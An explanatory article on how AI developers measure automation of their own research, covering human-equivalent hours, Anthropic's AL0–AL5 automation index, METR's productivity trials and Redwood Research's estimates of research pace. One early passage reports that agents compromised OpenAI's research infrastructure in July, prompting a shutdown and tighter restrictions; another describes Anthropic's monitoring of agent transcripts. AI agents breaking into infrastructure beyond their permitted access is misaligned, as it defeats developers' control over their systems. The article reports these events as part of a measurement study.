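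In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Later figures suggest that it seldom completes such tasks without help. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam estimated that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human about 16 minutes, and agents at Google on tasks that take nine. The 16 minutes include an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for errors in the AI's tools.

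OpenAI cautions that its September success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. If agents succeeded at 35 of 100 tasks, failed at 35 and had unclear results on 30, the published rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anything from 35% to 65%. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. They might hand over harder work as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress, or learn to avoid tasks that agents fail at, which would exaggerate it.

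The September post also warns that its metrics cover most but not all agent use, and that compute and the tasks agents can't do may limit progress. Its mid-August figures come from an unusual period. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down part of its training system after agents compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored that part with tighter restrictions, and on 7 August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class work fell by 59% in the reinforcement-learning jobs OpenAI analysed, and other models took up about 85% of the difference. Some of the agents' work that month may have gone into adapting to the new rules.

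### Human-equivalent hours

Success rates can be used to estimate human-equivalent hours, the measure of useful labour. If agents attempt 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours and complete 46 of them, they deliver 138 human-equivalent hours, however long the agents ran.

The hard part is estimating how long a person would have taken. Epoch AI tried this on the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It collected 7,524 pull requests (proposed code changes) that OpenAI had merged between April 2025 and June 2026. It gave three AI models each pull request's description, commit messages, number of lines changed in each file and a sample of the new code. Each model estimated how long an experienced engineer who already knew the codebase would need to produce the same change alone and without AI. The estimate included design, testing and debugging, but not meetings or waiting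 for review. Epoch AI took the median of the three estimates and spread those hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change.

They then looked at 41 core contributors, counting each day on which one of them contributed as a contributor-day. In the second quarter of 2026, the output on 8.2% of contributor-days would have taken an unassisted engineer 24 hours or more. The share was 2.0% a year earlier, but that figure is very uncertain because it rests on only 101 contributor-days. The rise from 1.0% in the last quarter of 2025 is more convincing, because that quarter had 578 contributor-days and the second quarter of 2026 had 844.

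The three models ranked the changes in almost the same order, but their estimates of the hours differed. For the typical change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Giving the models more time to think, and then better tools, made little difference on a sample of 20 changes. This shows that the method is stable, but all three models could still be wrong in the same direction. METR tested a similar method on full records of agents' sessions, and the estimates were consistently within a factor of two to three of human ones. Epoch AI gave its models less information, so METR's result does not directly apply to them.

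Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's classifier to identify Codex requests that would take a person more than eight hours. They found that the share of individual users who had submitted such a request had risen nearly tenfold since the start of 2026. But Vaughan notes that they do not report the classifier's accuracy.

Even perfect estimates of how long a person would need to do the same work would not measure time saved. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's systems, which cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do the same, but Anthropic says the work would not otherwise have happened, so the company did not save four years of anyone's time. For this reason, Epoch AI treats its own figures as an upper bound on time saved.

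To convert agents' running time into human-equivalent hours, a developer can start with a random sample of agent sessions. Suppose the sample covers 1,000 agent-hours, and experienced engineers judge that the accepted work would have taken a person 330 hours. People spent 80 hours instructing the agents and correcting their work. The developer already counts those 80 hours as human labour, so it subtracts them from the 330 and credits the agents with 250 hours. Each agent-hour then replaces a quarter of a human hour. The developer would need to repeat this for each kind of work and each new model. People should make at least some of the estimates, so that the developer can check whether AI judges are too generous.

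### How people spend their time

Subtracting those 80 hours requires a record of them. Chan and colleagues propose that companies use software to track how researchers divide their time between activities. The records would show how much human attention agents require, and could show whether people have moved from writing code to checking it. A company could also use them to see whether its staff have enough time to oversee the agents.

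OpenAI reported that the documented workweeks its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, partly because of new hires and partly because existing staff changed focus. This was the largest absolute increase of any major research area. The figure covers only people's time, so it does not show how agents' work on safety changed.

The word "documented" matters because a figure based on records can also rise when staff keep better records. Overlapping work can cause errors too. A researcher who spends an hour supervising four agents, each on a different project, could log an hour for each project. The company can easily spot this by adding up everyone's entries, since the total will exceed the hours people worked. It can then divide the hour among the projects.

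Tracking software also raises privacy concerns, and people may behave differently if they think their manager will read the results. Asking a sample of staff to record their activities for one week each quarter would be less intrusive than continuous tracking, and probably good enough for an account of a whole company.

### One developer's labour

The developer from the compute example employs 400 people in research and engineering. Each works 125 days over six months, for a total of 50,000 human workdays. Its agents run for 150,000 agent-workdays, or three for each human workday. Per human workday, the developer pays its staff $4,000 and uses $800 of inference at list prices. Its sampling exercise shows that an agent-workday replaces a quarter of a human workday. According to its line labels, 85% of the merged code came from AI.

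| Unit | Calculation | AI share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running time | 150,000 ÷ (150,000 + 50,000) | 75% | How much of the total working time was agents' running time? |
| Human-equivalent work | 37,500 ÷ (37,500 + 50,000) | 43% | How much of the labour, measured in human workdays, did agents supply? |
| Cost | $800 ÷ ($800 + $4,000) | 17% | How much of the combined bill for staff and agents went on agents? |
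| Lines of code | From the line labels | 85% | How much of the merged code did AI write? |

The 75% and the 17% are input shares. The 85% is part of the work share but covers only code. The 43% is the best single estimate of how much labour AI supplied, but it is also the least certain of the four. If the conversion factor could be anywhere from 0.16 to 0.4, a 2.5-fold range like the spread between Epoch AI's judges, the share could be between 32% and 55%. The developer should publish the running time and the factor with the result, so that readers can recalculate the share using their own factor.

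The agents' share of the cost depends heavily on which price the developer uses. At list prices, its agents cost $40 million over the six months. But they used 2.5 million accelerator-hours, which would cost about $6 million at a rental price of $2.50 an hour, making their share 3%. List prices are better for comparisons with companies that buy their AI tools from others, while the rental price is closer to what the developer gave up to run the agents.

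AI's share of the code needs to be corrected for length. If AI code takes 1.83 times as many lines as human code for the same job, its 85% share of lines corresponds to 76% of what the code does. Neither figure includes work other than coding.

Adding the agents' 37,500 workdays to the 50,000 human ones gives a total 1.75 times as large, but the developer is not necessarily moving 1.75 times as fast. The total also doesn't show which tasks the agents did or how much they could do without a person's help.

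## Grading research tasks by how much AI does

A developer can measure how much agents do without a person's help by grading tasks instead of counting hours. It lists the tasks that make up its research, grades each one by how independently AI performs it, and gives each one a weight, such as its share of staff time. It then adds up the weights of the tasks that reach a chosen grade. If coding has a weight of 30% and is the only task AI leads, then AI leads 30% of the work.

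A grade is more informative than a record of whether people used AI. In an Anthropic staff survey, engineers and researchers said they used Claude in 60% of their work, most often to fix errors in code and to understand the codebase. That percentage doesn't distinguish someone who looked up a command from someone who handed a whole project to Claude.

### The six grades

Epoch AI published a scale from 0 to 5 along with its list of research tasks in June 2026. Anthropic's index uses the same scale and labels the grades AL0 to AL5, with AL short for automation level. The last column of the table is an invented example in which someone has to find out why a training run has started to go wrong.

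| Grade | Name | What AI does | The faulty training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the fault alone |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing, which don't change how the work is done | The engineer asks a model what an error message means |
| AL2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | A model writes a script to plot the logs, and the engineer checks it and studies the plots |
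| AL3 | Collaborates | Large pieces of the task under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces together | The engineer names three possible causes, an agent tests each one, and the engineer decides what to fix |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | The engineer tells an agent to find and fix the fault, redirects it once and approves the fix |
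| AL5 | Autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | An agent notices the problem, finds the cause, tests a fix and restarts the run |

The grades describe who does the work, not how well they do it. An agent that fixes the run on the first attempt and an agent that needs four attempts both get AL4 if the engineer only supervises.

The grade also depends on how finely the developer divides the work. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to write the code for an experiment, then launch it, plot the results and draft a summary. The agent does each of these four jobs almost alone, but the researcher decides what comes next and puts the pieces together. The experiment is AL3 if the developer records it as one task, but each job is AL4 if the developer records them separately. A developer could therefore raise its index just by recording work in smaller pieces.

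The definition of AL5 varies too. Epoch AI allows a little human involvement, whereas Mint describes Anthropic's AL5 as a system that identifies a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it with no human involved. If an engineer looks at a finished fix for ten seconds before it goes live, the task could be AL5 by Epoch AI's definition and AL4 by Anthropic's.

AL4 can therefore include both careful supervision and almost none. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and about 50 of them reach a person. This system looks for dangerous behaviour, so it is separate from the supervision AL4 refers to. But with about 30,000 agents running at any time, people can hardly be reading most of what the agents do. It would help if developers reported how much AL4 work people had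 reviewed.

The share of work at each grade is a better summary than the average grade, because the steps between grades aren't equal. Suppose all the work at one company is at AL3, while a rival has half its work at AL1 and half at AL5. Both average 3, but half of the rival's research would continue without its staff.

### Anthropic's index

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published a prototype of the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, one of its three measures of the pace of AI development. The company built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati* reports that in July researchers sampled 20% of activities each week, and a Claude-based agent catalogued 15,000 tasks.

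In August, Claude led 26% of the measured work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. None of the work was at AL5 and more than 90% was at AL3 or above, so AL3 alone made up at least 64%. In the rest, less than 10%, AI did no more than assist.

Some news reports described these grades imprecisely. TecnoAndroid wrote that the models do the 26% autonomously, but a person still supervises and approves work at AL4. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the finding the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models, although the 26% measures a share of work rather than speed.

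The index doesn't measure research ability either, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out. In October, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that an unnamed contact at Anthropic had predicted that AI would beat human researchers at AI research in nine months. The index can't confirm or refute that forecast because it shows how Claude and the staff divided the work, not how well Claude would have done the parts that people kept.

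One outside assessment is consistent with the absence of AL5 work. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had concluded AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This supports the index only loosely, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covers acceleration rather than the grading of tasks, and Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

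### When Claude grades Claude's work

An obvious objection to the index is that Claude largely graded its own contribution. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the problem of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as well as the lack of a standard method. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic calls the index an early-stage tool.

Anthropic also plans to embed independent evaluators from several organisations to monitor figures like these. They would have access to systems and data comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. This could answer the objection if the evaluators grade a sample of tasks themselves, but it doesn't make the August figures more reliable.

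Neither Mint nor EconoTimes reports how Anthropic weighted the tasks or how often human graders agreed with Claude. The rate of agreement matters much more than the sample size, because grading errors could shift the 26% a lot further than chance would. With 15,000 randomly chosen tasks of equal weight, chance would usually shift it by less than one percentage point.

Suppose 90% of the work is really at AL3 or AL4, and Claude confuses those two grades one time in ten. If *t* is the true share at AL4, then:

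0.9*t* + 0.1(0.9 − *t*) = 0.26

This gives a true share of about 21%. Claude is equally likely to mistake AL3 for AL4 and AL4 for AL3, but there are many more AL3 tasks, so it misgrades more of them. If it confused the grades 20% of the time, the true share would be 13%.

The February figure of under 1% makes errors that large less likely. Epoch AI published its scale in June, so Anthropic almost certainly graded February's work later, from saved records. If half of that work had been at AL3 and Claude had graded a tenth of the AL3 work too high, the index would have been about 5%.

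This reasoning fails if very little work was at AL3 in February. It also fails if the records changed. By August, agents may have been writing more of the messages and documents, and their accounts of a job may leave out much of the guidance people gave them.

A developer can measure the error rate by drawing a few hundred tasks at random and asking two people who didn't work on them to grade each one without seeing Claude's grade. If the two people often disagree, the definitions of the grades are probably too vague. If they agree with each other but not with Claude, Claude's grades are wrong. A model from another company could grade the same tasks as a further check. An open model would be most practical, because the developer could run it on its own chips and keep the records confidential.

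### Old weights and new weights

Even if every grade is right, the index depends on the weights. Suppose coding is the only task that has reached AL4, and its share of staff time has fallen from 50% before AI tools to 20% now.

| | Share of staff time before AI | Share of staff time now | At AL4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 50% | 20% | Yes |
| Everything else | 50% | 80% | No |
| **Index at AL4** | **50%** | **20%** | |

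Statisticians have the same problem when they measure inflation. Suppose a household buys 10 packets of coffee and 10 of tea at $1 each. The price of coffee then doubles, and the household switches to 4 packets of coffee and 16 of tea. The old basket has gone from $20 to $30, a rise of 50%. The new basket would have cost $20 at the old prices and now costs $24, a rise of only 20%. Both calculations are correct. A Laspeyres index uses the old basket, and a Paasche index uses the current one.

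Old and new baskets give different price indexes because households buy less of whatever becomes expensive. Similarly, staff spend less time on whatever AI takes over. The index measures how much of their former work AI now leads if it uses the old time weights, and how much of their current time goes on AI-led work if it uses the new ones.

Current staff time is a particularly poor weight for highly automated work. If coding reached AL5 and took no staff time, its weight would be zero, and the index would be 0% even though AI was doing half of the original work.

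Statistical offices often deal with changing baskets by updating the weights regularly and linking the changes together. That doesn't work for an index of tasks. If coding reached AL4 under the old weights, it would add 50 points. If everything else reached AL4 later, under the new weights, it would add another 80, and the index would show AI leading 130% of the work.

Another option is to weight tasks by human-equivalent hours, the time they would take without AI. Suppose a team now works 100 hours a week, 20 of them on coding, and its code would have taken 200 hours to write without AI. Coding then accounts for 200 of the 280 human-equivalent hours, or 71%. This weight doesn't shrink as AI gets faster, but it grows whenever agents write code that nobody needs.

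The old weights are best for a headline figure that tracks one company over a few years, because the index then changes only when a grade changes. The developer should also publish the figure calculated with current weights, along with the grades for each category of work so that readers can apply their own weights.

Anthropic has task baskets from at least two dates, January and July 2026. If it weighted the July tasks by staff time, the 26% figure may understate how much of its staff's former work Claude now leads. If it counted every task equally, many small agent tasks could have raised the figure.

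### New tasks

A fixed basket of tasks leaves out work that did not exist when the developer chose the tasks. For example, people now write instructions for agents and check their output. Agents also do jobs that the developer would never have given to a person, such as the 800 fixes that Claude made to Anthropic's systems in April.

Suppose the original basket has 100 tasks of equal weight, 26 of them at AL4. Agents then start doing 50 new tasks, all at AL4. With a current basket, the index rises to 76 out of 150, or 51%, even though nothing has changed in the original 100 tasks. If people instead take on 30 new tasks supervising agents, the index falls to 26 out of 130, or 20%. With a fixed basket, it stays at 26% in both cases.

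TecnoAndroid reports that Anthropic made a comparison with the January basket and found no increase in entirely new tasks for people. This is some evidence against the view, held by some participants in the CSET workshop, that research will keep creating new kinds of work that need humans. However, six months is a short time, and an AI grader might sort an unfamiliar task into a familiar category. Separately, new tasks for agents could have raised the 26%.

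### The last human step

The index can also give very little weight to a task that limits the pace of all the others. Suppose each change to a training recipe takes 49 hours of design, coding and testing, followed by one hour of review by a senior researcher. Agents take over the 49 hours of work at AL4, so the index with the old weights is 98%. But if only one researcher can do the reviews and has 20 hours a week for them, the company can make no more than 20 changes a week, however many agents it runs.

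Human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Developers should therefore publish a list of the tasks that still depend on people and how long work waits for each one.

### Comparing two companies

Anthropic has suggested that other developers could measure and publish their figures in the same way, as a Korean programmers' forum explains in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026). But using the same scale would not be enough to make the results comparable. Suppose two companies grade their work perfectly and weight it by their own staff time:

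| | Coding as a share of all work | Coding at AL4 | Other work at AL4 | Index at AL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Company B | 20% | 70% | 15% | 26% |

Company B has automated more of its coding and more of its other work, but its index is much lower because it does less coding. If both companies gave coding a weight of 50%, the index would be 35% for Company A and 42.5% for Company B.

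To make their indices comparable, companies would need to share:

- **Tasks:** the same list, the same boundary and the same rule for what counts as one task.
- **Grades:** the same definitions, especially for AL5 and for the supervision that AL4 requires.
- **Weights:** one common set, which each company could use alongside its own.
- **Records:** the same kinds of source. Chat messages miss work that nobody discussed, and code repositories miss most planning.
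- **Graders:** a common test. Each company's grader could mark the same few hundred invented task records, which people have already graded, and the company could publish its error rates.

The common test is probably the most urgent, because each company is likely to use its own model as the grader. Two graders could both agree with people 90% of the time and still give different results if one mostly graded tasks too high and the other too low.

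Epoch AI proposed its list of tasks partly to give researchers a common vocabulary, and OpenAI has used it to sort its agents' tokens by task. But OpenAI's success rates cover only work that researchers chose to give to agents, whereas Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the research work it measured, including what people did themselves. These figures therefore can't show which company has automated more of its research.

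## Testing how much faster people work with AI tools

Uplift is how much more people get done with AI, compared with a baseline of what the same people would have got done without it. A task grade records how independently AI works, so it doesn't measure uplift.

In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign tasks to be done with or without AI, and the tasks done without AI are the baseline. Before-and-after studies compare a team's records with those from its own past. Survey respondents have to imagine working without AI. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of these agents, self-reports are the most common evidence.

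Researchers also disagree about what to count. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in studies of coding assistants. A typical study used five. They conclude that the assistants can help, but that the evidence doesn't support a simple claim that holds in every setting.

Trials usually report a change in time, which is easy to convert to uplift. If a task takes 20% less time with AI, the uplift is 1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25.

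### METR's 2025 trial

Early trials found large gains. Developers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a JavaScript task 55.8% faster than a control group. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) describes a trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company that found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff.

Becker, Rush and colleagues criticised both kinds of trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The JavaScript task was to build a very basic web server, which is unlike most software work and probably similar to examples in the models' training data. Trials in real companies tended to count lines of code or pull requests, and AI can increase both without anyone getting more done.

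METR's trial gave 16 developers real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add in advance, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on that task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, though they didn't have to use AI at all.

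The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), which is an uplift of 0.84. The raw averages differed by 34%, but judging by the developers' forecasts, the tasks assigned to the AI group were by chance slightly harder. The 19% figure corrects for this.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing, they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts' predictions were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers' forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, so their mistake was about AI's effect rather than about judging time in general. Their estimate of a 20% cut amounts to an uplift of 1.25, about 50% higher than the actual 0.84.

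In screen recordings, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' deep knowledge of their projects, the projects' size and the AI's unreliability all contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might help a great deal.

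When AI was allowed, the developers wrote 47% more lines of code for each hour of work they had forecast. They also took 19% longer, so they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour worked. A company that counted lines would have recorded a gain in productivity.

The slowdown METR measured is out of date, because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's agents. The gap between how fast people believed they worked and what METR measured is more worrying, because it is a reason to distrust later surveys too.

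### When people won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. The original developers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These estimates correspond to uplifts of 1.22 and 1.04, and both intervals include no effect.

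METR writes these results as −18% and −4%, which are easy to misread. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original developers as essentially unchanged, but it had moved from a slowdown to a speedup.

METR doesn't trust the new estimates much either. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

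Holding back even one such task can greatly reduce the measured uplift. For example, a developer might have nine tasks that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. Together, the ten tasks take 110 hours by hand and 83 with AI, an uplift of 1.33. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured uplift falls to 1.11.

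Developers also left tasks unfinished after the coin toss. One completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. If people abandon the hardest unaided tasks, the remaining ones make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers ran agents in the background while working on something else, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

Most of these problems would make the measured uplift too low. METR believes AI tools were probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes the trial method as unreliable for current tools.

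No later randomised trial seems to have produced a better estimate. METR's spring 2026 survey says that most relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and cites METR's own two trials as the exceptions. There is therefore no good experimental estimate of uplift from the agents that AI developers use now. This problem will get worse as the tools improve, because the people who gain most from them are also the least willing to take part in an experiment.

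### Estimating uplift from code records

Using company records avoids this problem because nobody has to give up AI, but the records can't separate AI's effect from the effects of everything else that changed. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), the number of characters developers typed rose by 587 a month among AI users and by 75 among non-users. The developers had chosen whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

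Records can also miss costs that appear later. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output.

Kwa (2026) tried to work out uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code. He used a standard economic model in which code and all other work multiply together:

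output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent on coding before they had AI. If other work stays the same and the amount of code grows by a factor of *M*, the uplift is *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

Code and other work may combine differently. If a researcher needs both, like left and right shoes, extra code is worth little without more of everything else. If one can replace the other, extra code is worth more. Kwa found that this hardly changes the answer, because researchers would also change how they spend their time:

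| How code and other work combine | Speedup in coding needed for eight times the code | Time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each needs the other | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Standard model | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| One largely replaces the other | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

Anthropic could narrow this down by publishing how much time its researchers spend coding.

The estimated uplift is much more sensitive to β. Kwa chose 0.5 because it was roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The uplift would be 1.9 with β at 0.3 and 4.3 with β at 0.7. Correcting for the greater length of AI code, using the same factor of 1.83 as before, cuts the increase in code to about 4.4-fold and the standard model's uplift to 2.1. Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though he notes that others at METR disagree.

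### Speed and value

METR surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026 about two kinds of uplift. Speed uplift is how much longer people's tasks would have taken without AI. Value uplift is how much more valuable their work is with AI, from the perspective of the worker, the team or its leaders. The median speed uplift was 3, but the medians on three questions about value were only 1.4 to 2.

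The difference arises because people take on tasks that AI has made quick. Say a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on analysis without AI, and the other 20 using AI to build dashboards that would have taken 100 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so the speed uplift is 3. But without AI the researcher would have skipped the dashboards and done 40 hours of analysis. If the dashboards are worth as much as 40 hours of analysis, the week produced 60 hours' worth of value instead of 40, an uplift of 1.5. If they are worth only ten hours of analysis, the researcher would have produced more value without AI, even though the speed uplift is still 3.

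Value is the better measure for an account of AI research, but it is harder to judge. METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third questions should match, since someone who would have needed two months without AI to do one month's work would have produced half the value in that month. The answers differed by more than METR expected.

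The median respondent put value uplift at 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected 2.5 a year later. METR thinks averages this high are plausible, but that people might have given lower answers if they had thought for longer. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may have been unusually keen on AI. METR's staff reported the lowest value uplift of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

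METR also looked at seven people who had reported a value uplift of at least ten on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, which is consistent with a belief in large gains. METR treats these answers as weak evidence because they varied enormously and nobody had to pay.

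### What Anthropic's staff report

Anthropic's staff have reported much larger gains with each new model. The Opus 4.6 figure comes from Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and the last two figures come from The Indian Express.

| Model | When | How staff reported it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | Survey of fewer than 20 people | 2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Slack poll of 130 people | 4 |
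| Claude Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Self-reports | About 6 |
| Most capable internal model | October 2026 | Informal Slack polls and interviews | About 12 |

The apparent sixfold rise in uplift in under a year is based on different groups, and the October figure covers only people who used the strongest model. Todd notes that the survey leaned towards the heaviest users. The Indian Express gives the figure of 12 as an average, while Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes it as the most that staff reported.

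According to Infobae, METR considered the October polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as a speedup of the whole company. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey, and it suspects that people answering earlier surveys were thinking of speed rather than value. If staff did the same in October, their value uplift could be far below 12. Newer models probably do help more, as the polls suggest, but the polls can't show how much more.

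### Redwood Research's objection

After the Mythos Preview poll, Redwood Research argued that a true fourfold uplift would be much more dramatic than Anthropic's other statements suggested. It defined uplift as how many times faster everyone at the company would have to work without AI to get as much done as they do now. For a fourfold uplift, meetings, planning and deciding what to try would all have to go four times as fast, as well as coding. This definition is closer to value than to speed. Redwood contrasted it with asking how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI, which could easily produce a larger number.

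Redwood then estimated what a fourfold uplift would do to progress. Research also needs compute for experiments, so four times as much labour does not produce four times as much research. Redwood's guess is 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times as much. It also assumes that research accounts for two thirds of AI progress, with the rest coming from larger training runs, which faster staff don't affect. For an uplift of *U*:

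pace of progress = (2/3 × *U*^0.55) + 1/3

An uplift of 4 gives a pace of about 1.75 times normal. In April, Redwood thought this very unlikely. It guessed an uplift of 1.55, which gives a pace of about 1.2 times normal by the same formula. Anthropic said in April that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's overall pace.

The evidence since then has weakened Redwood's case. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, though it would not be surprised by a multiple of 1.3 or 3. Infobae reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed Redwood's formula, had expected a pace of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026)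 also found it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by mid-July.

Progress has therefore probably become as fast as a fourfold uplift would imply, about half a year after Redwood judged that unlikely. This makes a large uplift in October much easier to believe, but it doesn't show that the fourfold figure was right in March, when staff were using an earlier model.

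The pace can't confirm the newer polls either, because by Redwood's formula an uplift of 6 gives a pace of 2.1 and an uplift of 12 gives 2.9, both within METR's range. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. With those exponents, doubling the pace could take an uplift of anywhere from 3.7 to 21. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

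### How a developer could run its own trial

An AI developer is in a better position than METR to run a trial, because it employs the participants and can see all their work. The developer from the earlier examples, which pays $4,000 per human workday, could run a trial of 200 tasks that each take a person two hours with AI or six without.

Staff list their tasks, and a coin toss determines which ones they do without AI. The 100 tasks done without AI take 400 hours longer in total than they would have with it, which is 50 workdays and costs $200,000. That is only 0.1% of the developer's labour over six months, but the cost rises as AI improves, because working without it adds more time. The trial would also leave out long projects, where agents may help more or less than they do on short tasks.

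Some staff will still resist. METR suggests shorter, more intensive trials with better pay. The developer could also use last year's model as the baseline, which people may accept more readily than no AI. The trial would then measure uplift over last year's model, which the developer couldn't compare with a figure for working without AI. METR has also considered assigning each person to work entirely with or entirely without AI. This would stop people from holding back individual tasks, but more people might refuse to take part, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

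The developer also needs a record of every task that staff held back or abandoned, with a forecast of how long it would have taken with and without AI. This takes a few minutes per task. In the example, the uplift on the tasks in the trial is 3. If staff held back tasks that would have made up 30% of their unaided hours, and expected AI to cut the time for those by 90%, the uplift on all the work would be 3.8. The developer should publish both figures, because the second relies on the kind of forecast that proved wrong in the 2025 trial.

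Software should record the time, since people who supervise several agents can't reliably remember how long each job took. The log has to record the supervisor's time separately from the elapsed time. Suppose a job would take a person six hours without AI, and an agent finishes it in three hours with 20 minutes of supervision. The uplift is 2 in elapsed time, which measures how much sooner the result arrived, and 18 in the supervisor's time, which measures the labour saved. Researchers can check the log against screen recordings, but these take a long time to analyse. METR's staff labelled 143 hours of video by hand for the 2025 trial. Screen recordings also have the same drawbacks as other tracking software.

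Reviewers then score the finished work without knowing whether AI helped. In METR's second trial, some developers said that the quality of their code or the number of tests they wrote depended on whether they could use AI, so comparing time alone could mislead. If two reviewers each spend half an hour on every task, reviewing takes another 25 workdays and costs $100,000. The reviewers would have to be senior staff, whose time may already be the bottleneck. They may also recognise AI-written code by its style, and some faults will only appear months later.

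The company should report how much the results vary as well as the average. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. A company that published only the last figure would greatly overstate the overall speedup. Calculating the spread takes almost no extra work, but when each person does few tasks, the highest individual result will be partly luck. Comparing many groups also makes it likely that some will differ by chance, so the company should decide which groups to compare before the trial starts.

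## From faster work to faster model progress

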